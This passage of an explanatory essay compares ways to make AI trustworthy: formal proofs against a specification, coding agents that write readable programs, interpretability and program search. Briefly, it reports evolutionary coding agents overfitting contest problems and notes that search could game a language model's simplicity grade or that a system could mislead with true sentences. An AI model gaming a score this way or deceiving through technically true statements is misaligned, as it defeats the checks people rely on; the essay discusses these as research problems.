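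Suppose an AI system controls the valve that fills a water tank. According to the world model, the water rises by at most 3 cm a minute while the valve is open. The specification requires that the water never rise above 100 cm. An added safety rule checks the level every minute and closes the valve if it has reached 95 cm. If the level is just under 95 cm at one check, it can't be above 98 cm at the next, so it never exceeds the 100 cm limit. The proof doesn't use any information about the rest of the controller, which could be a neural network that nobody understands.

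The guarantee holds only to the extent that the world model is accurate. If the sensor sticks or rain gets into the tank, the water may overflow even though the proof is correct. A tank is also far simpler than what a language model deals with, such as a company's email or a conversation with a distressed person.

For systems that deal with people, the specification is the harder problem. "Never deceive the user" is not yet a mathematical statement. A rule against writing false sentences would be more exact, but a system could obey it and still mislead someone with true ones. "Cause no harm" requires deciding what counts as harm, to whom and over what period. People disagree about these questions, and the proof would still succeed if an error made the specification too weak.

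Supporters can reply that many useful specifications are narrower. For instance, AlphaEvolve proposed a simpler version of a circuit for one of Google's chips, and engineers had to confirm that it still worked like the original, which served as the specification. Similar guarantees for the software that confines an AI system, or for the equipment it controls, would be valuable even if nobody could define good conduct.

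The proposal remains mostly a research programme. In 2024 ARIA, a British government research agency, committed £59 million to developing the tools, but nobody has produced such a guarantee for a general-purpose AI model. The Riemann proof weakens one objection, that nobody could write proofs long enough. It doesn't show that a short enough proof exists for a large neural network, and researchers have already had trouble with compact proofs for tiny transformers.

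### Are coding agents the automated design Flint wanted?

AI agents now write large programs in the programming languages people use, with named functions and comments. This is the automated design Flint hoped for only if the agents also split their code into parts that are easy to describe.

Coding agents that evolve programs to raise a score don't reliably produce readable ones. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu et al., 2026) studied 121 runs of four systems similar to AlphaEvolve. The most common change was adjusting a number, and about 30% of the lines that a typical run added were exact copies of lines it had deleted earlier. When the researchers took programs from the middle of a run and tuned only their numbers, 13 of 15 did at least as well as the run's final program. A tuned number is much like a weight, in that it has its value because that value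 scored well. Two of the four systems also overfitted on at least 30% of contest problems, so their gains on the visible score didn't carry over to hidden tests.

Agents can write more readable code when someone asks for it. The shorter Riemann proof has a compact edition of 76,000 lines and a readable one of about 300,000. Even the readable edition is more than 50 times shorter than the original, so most of the original's length was unnecessary. AlphaEvolve's users can also have a language model grade each program for simplicity and add the grade to the program's score. This gives search the pressure towards readable results that Flint said it lacked. But the grade is only a language model's opinion, and a search could find programs that get high grades without being simple.

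For AI safety, it matters more whether agents can write code that replaces a trained network. Goworek and colleagues' results suggest that this depends on the task. Claude Opus 5 wrote a Python program for Breakout that scored 580. The MIT researchers' trained network scored 25, but it was a weak baseline. Other researchers reported 679 for a well-tuned trained network, though they may have counted points differently. At this simple game, readable code seems to do nearly as well as a trained network.

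Handwritten digits were much harder. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra to write the weights of a network that recognises them, without tools or access to the pictures. It designed detectors for strokes, loops and bars, and its networks averaged 50% accuracy. Comparing each picture with the average picture of each digit gave 82%, and a trained network of the same size reached 97%. An agent that could study the pictures and test its code would surely do better, but the result fits the history of computer vision, where learned features outperformed hand-designed ones.

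Coding agents supply something like automated design for problems whose solution someone could write down. Nobody has shown that they can do the same for language, or replaced a whole language model with code. The agents are also trained networks. People can check the code an agent writes without understanding the agent, but only if the code is short and clear enough to read, or comes with a specification exact enough for a computer to check the code against.

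### The five approaches compared

| Approach | What trust rests on | Largest demonstrated case | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding a trained network | Explanations that correctly predict the effects of interventions | Partial accounts of commercial models such as Claude Opus 4.6; nearly complete ones only for very small networks | Nobody can tell whether the unexplained part matters |
| Training a readable network | Circuits small enough for a person to follow | Weight-sparse models of Python code, with up to tens of millions of nonzero weights | 100 to 1,000 times as much compute for the same ability |
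| Explicit design | The builders' understanding of each part and how the parts fit together | Cyc, with 30 million handwritten rules | Writing down enough knowledge, and using it quickly |
| Program search | Reading the code, and a score that reflects the real goal | AlphaEvolve's programs of up to hundreds of lines, including a short scheduling rule for all of Google's data centres | Many tasks have no automatic score, and search can exploit a flawed one |
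| Formal checking | An exact specification and a reliable checker | The Riemann hypothesis, in 17 million lines of Lean | Safe conduct has no exact specification |
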